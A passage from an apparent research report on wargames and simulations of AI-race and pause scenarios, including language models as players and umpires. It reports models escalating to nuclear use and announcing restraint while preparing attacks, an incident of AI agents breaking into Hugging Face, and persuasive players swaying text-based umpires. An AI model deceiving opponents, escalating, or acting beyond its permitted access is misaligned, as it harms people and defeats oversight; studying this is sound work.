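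Bueno de Mesquita thinks bargaining in the European Union is too cooperative for the original model. His newer model beat its competitors in most tests on the same data, but he both designed it and ran the tests. He also expects it to work less well when parties trade favours across issues. American and Chinese negotiators might, for example, exchange safety commitments for access to chips. Someone also has to define the line before the model can produce a forecast. The model can then estimate the length of an extension, but it can't generate options that aren't on the line, such as Alder offering to sell its spare computing power to South.

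### What a handful of games can show

Suppose an event has probability $p$ in each game. The chance that it doesn't occur in any of $n$ independent games is $(1-p)^n$. If we rule out any $p$ that would make this less than 5 percent, the largest value left is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an event occurs in none of the games played, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate is 53 percent for four games, 35 percent for seven, and 7 percent for 43. Nobody used nuclear weapons in the four plays of the RAND social scientists' Cold War game, but that record is compatible with nuclear use in half of all such games. The claim that no Intelligence Rising team delayed deployment over safety is based on 43 games.

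Comparing two versions of a game takes more runs. Suppose the pause really fails in 60 percent of games without inspections ($p_1$) and 30 percent with them ($p_2$), and let $\bar p$ be the average, 45 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs this many games of each version:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 42$$

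With ten players per game and nobody playing twice, 84 games would need 840 people. If inspections lowered the failure rate only from 45 to 30 percent, the researcher would need about 163 games of each version.

A more affordable study might run ten games of each version and find six failures in one and three in the other. Even if inspections made no difference, the nine failures would split at least this unevenly by chance 37 percent of the time, so this seemingly large difference would be weak evidence that inspections matter.

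These calculations assume that the games are independent, which they aren't if the same people run or play several of them. A facilitator who thinks secret projects usually leak will tend to expose them in every game. If each facilitator runs $m$ games and $\rho$ measures how similar one facilitator's games are, from 0 to 1, the effective number of games is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the three facilitators of Intelligence Rising had each run a third of the 43 games, a $\rho$ of 0.1 would make those games equivalent to about 18 independent games and raise the 7 percent limit to 15 percent. A $\rho$ of 0.3 would make them equivalent to about nine and raise the limit to 29 percent. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for these games. At 0.1, three facilitators could not provide the equivalent of more than 30 independent games, however many they ran. Recruiting new facilitators would therefore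 help more than running more games with the same ones. Players who return, or who have all read the same essays about AI, also make the games less independent.

Green's results also have this limitation, because his 105 role-play forecasts covered only eight conflicts. The number of conflicts matters more than the number of forecasts for predicting how well role-playing would do on a new conflict. Seven successes in eight conflicts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 47 percent to almost 100 percent.

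### Testing without a past transition

Green disguised past conflicts and asked people to predict how they ended, which can't be done for a transition to AGI because none has happened yet. His conflicts did resemble AI governance in one important way, since each had a few parties with a lot at stake. But he always asked people to predict a decision by the parties themselves. In an AI wargame, an umpire must also decide whether a training run succeeds or an inspector notices it. Green's results therefore give some reason to trust how such a game predicts bargaining, but not the odds the umpire assigns to these other events.

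Researchers could start with smaller decisions about AI, such as whether a company will accept a particular outside evaluator or whether two governments will agree to share reports of accidents. Before each decision, they should record forecasts from role-plays, formal models and informed people, with "none of these" among the options. They should then check whether any method beats a forecast that nothing will change. Accurate forecasts would still be only weak evidence that a method could predict decisions in a crisis over AGI, which might be faster and more dangerous than anything in the test.

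Defenders of wargames can reply that a game may reveal an overlooked possibility without estimating its probability. A few games are often enough to reveal one. A move that players make in 30 percent of games has a 92 percent chance of appearing at least once in seven games. But if a move appears in exactly one of seven games, its true rate could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to 58 percent.

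Before the New Zealand government split up a competitor of Contact Energy in 1999, Contact's executives role-played the managers of the companies that would compete in the new electricity market. The behaviour in the role-play contradicted their beliefs about the market so strongly that they ignored it. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". This is a single anecdote, and companies may be less likely to remember role-plays that were wrong.

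Green objects that if game theory can't forecast, its other uses may be ill-founded. He has a point when a discovery depends on how people would respond. If a player invents a compromise that no real government would accept, the game hasn't found a way to save the pause. The objection is weaker when someone can check the idea in another way. For example, an engineer can judge whether Cedar could hide a training run among its customers' work, wherever the idea came from.

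An outcome that occurs in only a minority of games can also be worth preparing for. Armstrong describes a negotiation between a forecasting institute and its publisher. Role-plays of it implied a 42 percent chance that the parties would cancel their contract, while people using unaided judgement put the chance at 12 percent. Agreement was still the most likely result in the role-plays, but the real parties cancelled.

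However, players may overestimate the probability of what they have just experienced. In a well-known example from Cato Unbound's exchange, people may think a dam collapse that drowns many Californians is more likely than a mass drowning in California from any cause, because the dam collapse is described in more detail. Someone who has spent five hours in a story that ends in nuclear war could make the same mistake about the events that led to it. Asking players for probabilities before and after the game would show how much the story had influenced them.

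The claim that wargames help people find new options also needs testing. Armstrong expects brainstorming to be better than game theory for this, and it might also be better than a wargame. A researcher could have similar groups spend five hours either playing the pause game or brainstorming about the pause, then ask specialists to judge which ideas are new and feasible without knowing which method produced them.

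## Using language models as players and adjudicators

A researcher who can't recruit 840 people for 84 plays of the pause game could have language models play all 84 games in a day. But the results are evidence about governments and companies only if the models respond to the situation roughly as people would.

### Giving a model a seat

Suppose a model plays Cedar, the developer that North wrongly suspects of breaking the pause. Each turn has five steps.

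1. The program that runs the game sends the model a role prompt, which tells it that it heads Cedar, wants to protect the company's business secrets and perhaps has a cautious temperament.
2. The program adds Cedar's private information, such as the fact that the extra power serves customers. Each seat is a separate request, so one model can play all five teams without any team's secrets reaching another.
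3. It adds a record of earlier turns, because the model retains nothing from one request to the next. The researcher decides how much of the record to include.
4. It states the allowed moves and asks for orders. The designer can offer a menu, invite free text or do both.
5. Once all five teams have answered, an adjudicator determines the consequences. It can be a rule table with dice or a second model that writes what happened. The program then tells each team what that team would know.

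Apart from cost, the main attraction of using language models is control. The researcher can run the game a hundred times, add inspections, and run it another hundred times with everything else unchanged. Human players would remember the first version when they played the second.

### Snow Globe

The best-documented system is Snow Globe, free software that Hogan and Brennen built at IQT Labs, part of an organisation that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. A moderator called the control collects the players' plans and adjudicates with the prompt "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month". Adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt produces events that no player ordered, as the "Nature" committee did in RAND's Cold War game. Several players can form a team, whose leader merges their answers into one. A person can replace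 the language model in any role, including the control.

The Snow Globe software finishes one of its exercises in under a minute on a consumer graphics card, while small groups of people need 20 minutes or more.

When adjudication goes wrong, the control usually repeats itself from turn to turn or invents plans that no player submitted. An invented plan could ruin the pause game. If the control wrote that Cedar had begun a secret training run, the company would no longer be innocent, even though its player never ordered one.

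Hogan and Brennen tested whether roles affect results by simulating a crisis between two fictional countries that claim the same province. A "dove" leader aimed to avoid war at all costs, and a "hawk" aimed to achieve a national goal even if that required starting a war. War broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one hawk and 14 of 20 with two hawks. The rise from 4 to 14 is very unlikely to be chance, but a gap as large as that between 1 and 4 would occur by chance about a third of the time. Since the hawks' prompts mention starting a war, the test mainly shows that the model follows instructions.

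More runs would make these percentages more precise, but all the runs would reflect the tendencies of one model. The earlier formula for games that share a facilitator also applies to runs that share a model. If the similarity $\rho$ between runs is 0.1, a thousand runs provide about as much evidence about decision-makers in general as ten independent games.

### Language models and 107 experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison between language models and people. In the study, 107 national security experts played a crisis game in 21 teams, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then simulated teams in the same game. The scenario places an American carrier group with a new AI weapon on board against Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team recommends rules for using the weapon, then learns that the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties,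 and recommends a response. The models played 80 games in each configuration.

GPT-3.5 and the experts showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose 13 of the 21 possible actions. For GPT-4, this was true of 8 actions. With 21 human teams, a gap of 20 percentage points on an action that half of them chose could still be statistically insignificant.

The models also reacted unexpectedly to the briefing, which listed the president's priorities, beginning with protecting American lives and ending with avoiding escalation. Including this list raised the share of games in which GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels by 17 percentage points. The expert teams always had the list, so we can't tell whether it would have affected them the same way.

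Lamparth and colleagues describe the simulated advisers' discussions as a "farcical harmony". The advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt emphasised that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict the one with hawks and doves. Lamparth and colleagues had one model write a whole team's conversation, while each leader in Snow Globe had a separate prompt. They also described players by character ("pacifist"), while Snow Globe used orders ("avoid war at all costs"). A designer who wants distinct players should probably use separate prompts and give each player its own aims.

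Later work with Snow Globe suggests the choice of model matters too. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which assistants personalised for each participant behaved surprisingly alike. They ran on Mistral 7B, a small model that often drifted towards diplomacy even when its role called for something else. GPT-3.5 did this less. In the main game, in April 2025, six people worked with assistants based on the larger GPT-4o, and assistants with roles such as "Aggressor" and "Tactician" gave recognisably different advice. Three quarters of those who answered a survey (which, with six participants, must mean three people out of four) said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered.

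None of this repeats the 2024 experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to write better ones still. They were less hopeful about the models' unpredictable strategic preferences, which better dialogue wouldn't necessarily change.

### Where escalation comes from

Early experiments gave language models a reputation for escalating conflicts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play national leaders. According to Stanford HAI's summary, all five escalated, in some cases to nuclear weapons. Results varied with the model and the prompt, and Rivera and colleagues warn against using such games to predict real events.

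In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It chose from 30 verbal descriptions of actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at once. The models' memory of older events faded, except for major betrayals.

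The models sometimes announced restraint while preparing an attack. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to make concessions or withdraw. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare.

Results differed sharply between games with and without deadlines. Payne's percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline, excluding one against itself, but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. These numbers are small, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might have caused the reversal.

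One rule in particular favours escalation. Occasionally, an accident replaces a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model is told it was an accident. Real accidents can also make an action more aggressive, but accidents in the game never make one milder. Payne has published the code, so others could test how much the rule matters.

Panda and Reddie blame the models' escalation on their training text. Strategists have written at length about threats and resolve but much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats. A model trained on this material could easily treat escalation as the normal response.

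*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the game's objectives may cause the escalation instead. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In their game, two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, have a border dispute. At first, the AI players set their own aims and avoided war. They avoided it again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

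League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which they say is too few to settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because players had no set goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The hawks and doves result suggests that goals matter, since the same model produced 1 war or 14 depending on its instructions. But training text could still influence how a model pursues the goal it is given.

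They propose an experiment to separate these explanations. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary only the source of the goals (the game or the player) and the form of the moves (chosen from a menu or written as free text). Running each of the four combinations 50 times would give 100 runs with goals set by the game and 100 with goals set by the player. That is enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference such as nuclear use in 40 percent of runs versus 60 percent. Testing whether the source of the goals matters more when moves come from a menu would take several times as many runs.

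A researcher can isolate the effect of language even more tightly by keeping the history of the game fixed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine rounds of escalation are identical every time, the model decides only the tenth, and only the language of the prompt changes. The rest of the title, "Try Asking It in Japanese", indicates that models recommend a strike less often when prompted in Japanese. The scenario makes launching attractive because only the model's side has nuclear weapons, a launch wins the game and nobody can retaliate. A launch is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave if the other side could strike back, but the language of the prompt should not affect the choice in any scenario.

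### Language models in an AI race

Pham and colleagues first checked whether seven language models understood the AI race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people, then had the models play it. The game is simple, but finding the best move takes arithmetic. An unsafe move is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and earns 1.4 more in the round, whatever the rival does, but it raises the winner's chance of losing everything.

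In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, each unsafe move adds 10 percentage points to the risk. The prize is 100, so a company that is certain to win gives up more than 10 in expected earnings to gain 1.4 from an unsafe move. Such a move makes sense mainly for a company that might otherwise lose.

The main check was a set of 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. When Pham and colleagues supplied the correct arithmetic, some later choices changed even though the rules hadn't. A model may therefore play recklessly because it has miscalculated rather than because it prefers to compete.

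Average rates of unsafe play can also hide differences between models. Models with similar averages differed in how they responded to a rival's last move and to being ahead or behind. These responses matter most to someone designing an agreement, because a developer that cuts corners on safety only after its rival does may keep to a pause that one cutting corners at random would break.

Language models can also play the parties to a voluntary commitment. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI providers, funders and regulators. It also outlines a possible addition, not a completed study, in which a provider promises a level of safety work and a regulator checks later, with a penalty for falling short. The paper says such simulations should be used to reveal which actors and information gaps matter, not to predict the size of an effect.

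### Unstable and persuadable umpires

A language model adjudicator may give different rulings on the same move. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how often this happens. He took 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each action came with the player's stated odds of success. The umpire turned these odds into a target number for a 20-sided die, and the die rolls stayed the same throughout.

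When Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro could only adjust a target from the rulebook, a second pass by the same model changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes, compared with 14 to 16 percent when the model set the target alone. In a game with 42 actions, that is one to three changed outcomes compared with about six. Using the other model for the second pass raised the share of changed outcomes by only about 3 percentage points.

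Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes moved by only 8, so 24 reversals must have gone one way and 16 the other. A single reversal can matter a great deal when the story depends on one event. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings. If each had an independent 15 percent chance of changing, at least one would change in 91 percent of repeats, or in 54 percent if the chance were 5 percent.

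Epstein's preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and he belongs to the project that publishes the exercise. The players followed scripts, so they could not adapt to the umpire. He also measured stability rather than accuracy. A rulebook that accepted every player's stated odds would be perfectly stable but would reward players who exaggerated.

Exaggeration is part of a wider problem, because an umpire that reads arguments may reward good writing. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), which describes a text-adventure test, warns that a persuasive player can negotiate with rules that exist only as text. Its remedy is to divide the umpire's work between one model that translates the player's words into an operation from a fixed list, ordinary code that determines the result, and another model that describes the result without adding facts. The program logs each translation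 and scans the descriptions for information that the code didn't produce.

In the pause game, Alder might submit three eloquent paragraphs arguing that nobody could detect its training run. The translating model would reduce them to "train in secret", and South would still have its 30 percent chance of noticing. The disadvantage is that a new idea, such as Alder offering its spare computing power to South, may not match any move on the list. A human umpire could rule on such cases while code handled the rest.

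### Substitutes for people or a subject of study

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for AI players in *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, which puts the cost of a typical government wargame at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Senior officials rarely have a free day, and Chinese or Russian participants with government connections are even harder to find. AI players could take their places, and designers could afford to run many different scenarios instead of a single one that leads to war. One of the paper's three authors works for Scale AI, an AI company with government customers.

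Inexpensive simulated players aren't necessarily accurate, though. Chinese officials are the hardest participants for organisers to recruit, and simulations of them are also the hardest to check against the real people.

Panda and Reddie think treating games between models as wargames is a category error. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, while games between models produce data about models. They would rather use AI to draft scenarios, help umpires judge unusual moves, advise human players and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. A mistake in any of these jobs can still bias a game, but people make the decisions the researcher wants to study.

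League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about models than about people, but think models are worth studying because they will increasingly advise decision-makers. This argument applies well to AI governance. If the head of Alder and the head of North's government both ask a model whether Cedar is cheating, the model's tendencies can influence both of their decisions. A game could then use the same models, versions and instructions as the real advisers, with people making the final decisions.

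*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) proposes controlled experiments on how language models respond to the number of great powers, the time horizon and communication. It does not claim that the models behave like people or states, but the experiments could still suggest hypotheses to test on people.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever play a matrix game as an expert does, because people bring grudges, friendships and a fear for survival to the game, and they forget things. She also doubts that a model would keep a secret or stay within the rules, and cites the Hugging Face break-in.

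Software can deal with some of these objections. A model can't reveal another team's briefing if it was never given that briefing, and code can reject illegal moves. Payne's game already simulates forgetting, though Cohen would reply that nobody knows exactly what people forget, so a simulation may forget the wrong things. Her point about relationships is harder to answer. In the Intelligence Rising game that ended in nuclear war, one player asked to play China because he expected his fellow students to want a happy ending. A researcher would have to anticipate that motive to include it in a prompt.

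The disagreement matters more once officials act on the results. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and argues that these systems need more research on safety, interpretability and explainability, because military organisations already use language models for insight into real decisions. It classifies games partly by how much creative freedom the players and the adjudicators have. This is useful because a game where players act freely and a rule table decides the outcomes has different weaknesses from one where players choose from a menu and an umpire uses their own judgement.

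A government could act on this concern by requiring an auditable safety case before a simulated game informs policy. The researcher would have to state what decision the result supports, explain why the models are suitable for that purpose, and provide prompts, model versions and logs that an outsider can check. A result used only to suggest a question for the next human game would need much less evidence than one used to support withdrawing from a pause.

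### Checks before trusting a result

| Check | How to do it in the pause game | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask each model what it knows, who has broken the pause and what the odds are | It recalls the rules but gets the current situation wrong |
| Wording | Rewrite the briefings, reorder the moves and translate the prompts | Inspections help under one wording and hurt under another |
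| Roles | Make North's leader cautious in some runs and reckless in others | North behaves the same way in both |
| Recall | Change facts so that the familiar ending no longer makes sense | The familiar ending occurs anyway |
| Several models | Repeat the game with models from different developers | The conclusion depends on the developer |
| Umpire | Resubmit the same orders, once in plain words and once with a persuasive argument | The argument changes the ruling |

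League and Dawson came across the recall problem in a set of Napoleonic games, in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. A model trained on many accounts of AI races could repeat their endings in the same way. To test for this, the researcher could give Cedar's extra power an obvious and public explanation. If North still accuses Cedar as often as before, the model is probably repeating a familiar story.

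Testing different wordings of the briefing may show that a percentage is unreliable even though the comparison is sound. Suppose that, under three versions of the briefing, the pause fails in 40, 60 and 75 percent of runs without inspections, and in 15, 30 and 50 percent with inspections. The failure rate depends too heavily on the wording to be worth quoting, but inspections reduce it by 25 to 30 percentage points each time, which is a reasonably stable finding about that model.

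To see a single decision most clearly, Rivera and colleagues suggest pausing a game just before a model might escalate and running that moment many times. If North withdraws in 95 of 100 repeats, its choice follows from the situation and the prompt. If it withdraws in only 50, the choice is effectively random, and the reasons stated in one run don't explain it.

Researchers comparing player models should keep the umpire fixed, with the same rules, model version and dice. Otherwise, a difference between two player models might come from the adjudication. Researchers should then change the umpire separately and count how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

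Benchmark games with human players are the most expensive check, and they matter most when the conclusion is about how people would behave. People and models should receive the same briefings and moves, and the researcher should compare who reacted to what, as well as how often the pause failed. If it failed in 12 of 20 human games, the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. Twenty games could therefore be enough to show that a model that breaks the pause in 95 percent of runs is a poor imitation of people, but not to determine whether one that breaks it in 45 percent is a good one.

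## Combining wargames, game-theoretic models and agent-based models

A researcher can use one method to supply what another lacks. But combining methods takes time and makes mistakes harder to find, so it is worth doing only when a single method can't answer the question.

| Combination | Gain | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model before the wargame | A narrow question that a few games can help answer | Little evidence about anything else | Players can make only the moves in the model |
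| A wargame before the model | Moves and values that the modeller had missed | Somebody has to turn conversations into numbers | One memorable game shapes the whole model |
| A simulation as umpire | Consistent answers to technical questions | Specialists, computers and waiting time | The simulation dictates the length and content of turns |
| A simulated public beneath a few players | Strategic actors who face a reacting crowd | Many runs for each combination of choices | The crowd keeps its old habits whatever the players do |

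### A model before the wargame

In the repeated version of RAND's race model, breaking the agreement starts a race that lasts until AGI arrives. A real government might forgive a breach sooner. Suppose the two countries race for a fixed number of rounds after a breach and then return to the agreement. With the earlier numbers ($c = 10$ and an 80 percent chance that each round ends without AGI), keeping the agreement is worth 72 to each country.

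If the punishment lasts one round, a country that has just cheated can expect $0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times (2 + 72) = 69.2$ from then on. Cheating is therefore worth

$$0.2 \times 66 + 0.8 \times (6 + 69.2) = 73.4$$

This is more than 72, so the agreement fails. If the punishment lasts two rounds, cheating is worth 71.6, and the agreement just survives.

The model shows that a second round of punishment matters, but not whether a real victim would keep racing for that long. A wargame can provide some evidence about that. The designer should start the pause game just after a breach, because players who began with an intact agreement might run out of turns before they had to decide whether to forgive one. The note-taker then records how long the victim keeps racing and why it stops.

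The designer might copy the model too closely. If the victim can only race or forgive, nobody will discover that it would rather demand compensation. The players should therefore keep their free-form action each turn, and the researcher should list any actions that don't fit the model.

### A wargame before the model

Suppose in one run, South's team proposes that each government deposit AI chips in a neutral country, which would keep the chips of any government that accelerates. RAND's model doesn't include this move, but a modeller can add it with one number, the value $b$ of the deposit.

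The prisoner's dilemma with $c = 10$ shows how large the deposit $b$ that the players proposed would have to be. If its rival restrains, a country gets 60 by restraining and $66 - b$ by accelerating, so a deposit worth more than 6 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. If the rival accelerates, the country gets 34 by restraining and $50 - b$ by accelerating, so a deposit worth more than 16 makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.

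Players can also reveal values that a modeller has missed. North's head of government might refuse to resume training because she doesn't want to be blamed for ending the pause. Unlike a deposit, blame is something a country may escape if both accelerate together. If blame reduces a country's payoff by 10 only when it accelerates alone, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

Disagreements within a team are useful too. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* recommends designing games to identify disagreements and preserve them for further research. If North's two players disagree about whether an accusation would make Cedar more open or more secretive, a modeller can build a version of the model for each view. The disagreement matters for the pause only if the two versions have different equilibria.

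Estimating payoffs from how teams play a wargame requires a lot of judgement. If a team accepts a deposit of 5 and refuses one of 10, this shows only that its limit lies between the two, and the team might have refused because of the game's victory condition rather than anything a government would care about. A modeller may also build a model around one exciting game and then cite the model as support for what happened in that game.

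### A simulation as umpire

In Global 21, which the US Naval War College calls the largest and most sophisticated wargame in its history, a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped umpires decide whether forces could find and track some of the ships. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days, according to *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026).

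In the college's traditional games, players write orders and then wait, usually overnight, while experts work out what happened. The simulation didn't suit this format because it needed exact positions, times, courses and speeds, which commanders at this level don't normally specify, and people to make decisions while it was running. So the organisers appointed a few players as a "Battle Watch" to follow events minute by minute and make the tactical decisions, within the limits of the orders the commanders had already submitted.

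This solution kept the simulation running but complicated the analysis. If a fleet lost a ship, analysts had to find out whether the commander's plan or a Battle Watch decision during adjudication had caused the loss. The tactical detail could also distract commanders from the larger decisions the game was about.

Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start to fit the game to the simulation. If a simulation takes an hour to run, for example, they may be tempted to plan the turns around that hour. In the pause game, an hour of computation after each of three turns would lengthen a five-hour game to eight hours. The organisers might then cut the time for talks, which would change what the game could show about negotiation.

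Simulation also requires secure computers, space and people who can tell whether a result makes sense. Compton and colleagues say simulation made the detection results more realistic, but they helped run the game and don't compare it with human umpires. They recommend using simulation only when the research question depends on outcomes that human umpires can't credibly determine.

Running the simulation before the players arrive avoids some of these problems. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, suggest simulating likely engagements in advance and giving umpires a table of probabilities. *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* (2019), a study of how to connect strategy and tactics in the college's games, also recommends using simplified models and deciding some events in advance.

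For the pause game, engineers could estimate how likely North is to detect training runs of three sizes, with three levels of concealment, and with or without inspectors on site. They could simulate each of these 18 cases a thousand times and put the results in a table. The umpire would then need only a few seconds to find the right row and roll the dice. If Alder hid its training run among its customers' work, however, the table might have no row for it, and the umpire would have to judge how likely North was to detect it.

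A table prepared in advance can't cover everything in a fast-moving game. The U.S. Naval War College's first war gaming forum found that weaknesses in real-time modelling made it hard for umpires to understand how each side's surveillance and countermeasures affected the other. The forum also discussed games about deterrence, where umpires struggle to determine whether a player's actions changed an adversary's choices. A better simulation of sensors could show whether North would notice the heat from a data centre, but not whether South decided against cheating for fear of being caught.

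The 2025 article also describes how simulated adjudication can affect people. Umpires may accept a precise-looking result that they would have questioned from a colleague (automation bias). Players may stop thinking about their opponent and try to "beat the machine". If Alder's players discovered that the simulation never detects training runs below a certain size, their success would show that they understood the software, but it wouldn't be evidence that small training runs would go undetected in reality.

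### A simulated public beneath three developers

The actors in an AI race may be few, but they often depend on a public that is too large to include as players. Suppose three developers must each decide whether to release a new system in January, with little testing, or in July, after proper testing. An agent-based model represents the public as 1,000 simulated people who can adopt a system or protest.

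Each January release harms 20 people, who protest. Another 100 people join once they see at least 30 protesters, 200 more once there are 120, and 400 more once there are 300. Everyone else may adopt a system, and a developer's payoff is its number of customers. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used thresholds like the protesters' in 1978 to explain how riots start.

Suppose that in the simulation, one January release produces 20 protesters and the protest stops there. Two releases produce 40, which is enough to bring in the next 100 people, and the protest grows to 140, then 340, then 740. The government suspends the January systems, which lose most of their customers.

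| Developers that release in January | Protesters | Customers of each January developer | Customers of each July developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 300 |
| 1 | 20 | 600 | 150 |
| 2 | 740 | 50 | 160 |
| 3 | 760 | 50 | None |

The developers can now choose strategically. If nobody else releases in January, a developer can double its customers from 300 to 600 by releasing then. Once one developer has chosen January, each of the other two does better by waiting, which leaves it with 150 customers instead of 50. In equilibrium, therefore, exactly one developer releases early.

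Leaving the public out of the model would change the result. Suppose that, without protests, two developers choosing January would get 400 customers each and the third 100, while all three choosing January would get 300 each. Every developer would then choose January whatever the others did. With the public included, all three choosing January would leave each with 50 customers.

The game doesn't determine which developer goes first. If they can't agree and each chooses at random, in equilibrium each developer releases in January with a probability of about 49 percent, and mass protests occur in about half of all cases. Each developer then gets about 190 customers on average, compared with 300 if all three waited. A wargame could show how people decide who goes first, or whether they agree to wait.

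The developers also can't know the public's thresholds exactly. If the first 100 people joined at 50 protesters instead of 30, the public would tolerate two early releases but not three, so two developers would release in January. Suppose the developers think, correctly, that there is an even chance the public will tolerate two releases. A second developer expects $0.5 \times 400 + 0.5 \times 50 = 225$ customers if it joins the first in January, compared with 150 if it waits. So two release in January, and mass protests follow half the time, even though every developer took the public into account. A second developer would join as long as it put the chance of tolerance above 29 percent.

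In a less simplified simulation, the number of people harmed would vary between runs. If each release independently harms each person with a 2 percent probability, a single January release sets off mass protests in about 2 percent of runs, and two releases fail to set them off in about 4 percent. Each payoff then has to be an average over many runs. *Strategic Agent-Based Modeling of Financial Markets* (2017) similarly combines agent-based simulation with game-theoretic reasoning because realistic models of trading are often too detailed to solve with algebra.

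A computer can apply these threshold rules to 1,000 people almost instantly. Replacing the rules with language models would let the simulated people read the news and argue, but it would be much slower. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites an epidemic simulation with 1,000 such agents that can take more than 90 hours on an ordinary computer. At that speed, running each of the four cases above 100 times would take 36,000 hours, or about four years. Better hardware would help, but the researcher should first have a reason to expect the conversations to change the result.

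Language models may also be poor substitutes for the three developers. The traffic paper reports that language models have trouble reaching stable outcomes when an equilibrium requires random choices, as it does here if the developers can't agree on who goes first.

However detailed the simulated public is, its behaviour may depend on what the developers do. People might tolerate more harm from a system that had passed an independent test, or much less from a company that had concealed an earlier accident. If the public's thresholds for harm stay fixed while the developers try new strategies, the researcher is calculating best responses to thresholds that those strategies could have changed.

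### Estimating a game from simulations

Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses a simulation to estimate the payoffs of a game that is too complicated to write down. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of this work, including studies of auctions, financial markets and network security. It argues that agent-based modelling alone is too flexible, because modellers can produce almost any outcome by choosing how the agents behave. Empirical game-theoretic analysis keeps the detailed simulation but looks for behaviour that makes sense for each player given what the others do.

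1. Write a few strategies for each player as computer code, such as "release in January" and "release in July".
2. Simulate each combination of strategies many times.
3. Average each player's payoffs for each combination and enter them in a table.
4. Solve this estimated game for its equilibria.
5. Search for a new strategy that does better against the others' equilibrium choices. Add the best one and repeat the process, or stop if the search finds no improvement.

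In the release-date example, the first round gives an equilibrium with one January release. A search might then find a limited January release that harms only 5 people on average. Suppose a developer that makes this limited release gets 250 customers on average, instead of the 150 it would get by waiting, even though the release raises the chance of mass protests to about 18 percent. The researcher adds this strategy to the game and solves it again. If both waiting developers made limited releases, mass protests would start in about half the runs, so developers might not use the strategy in the new equilibrium, even though it looked good when only one of them used it.

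A partial list of strategies can be misleading. Wellman and colleagues give an example with two players and four strategies, which the researcher adds to the analysis in the worst order. At the equilibrium found with only the first strategy, a player could gain 3 by switching to one not yet included. The possible gain rises to 4 after the second strategy is added and 5 after the third, then falls to zero with the fourth. A search for the best response to the first strategy would have found the fourth immediately. But this approach isn't always the quickest, and in one simple auction game, even adding random strategies could speed up the analysis considerably.

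The number of combinations grows quickly. With $n$ players and $k$ strategies each, there are $k^n$, so four players with five strategies have $5^4 = 625$. If the players are interchangeable, it matters only how many choose each strategy, and the number falls to
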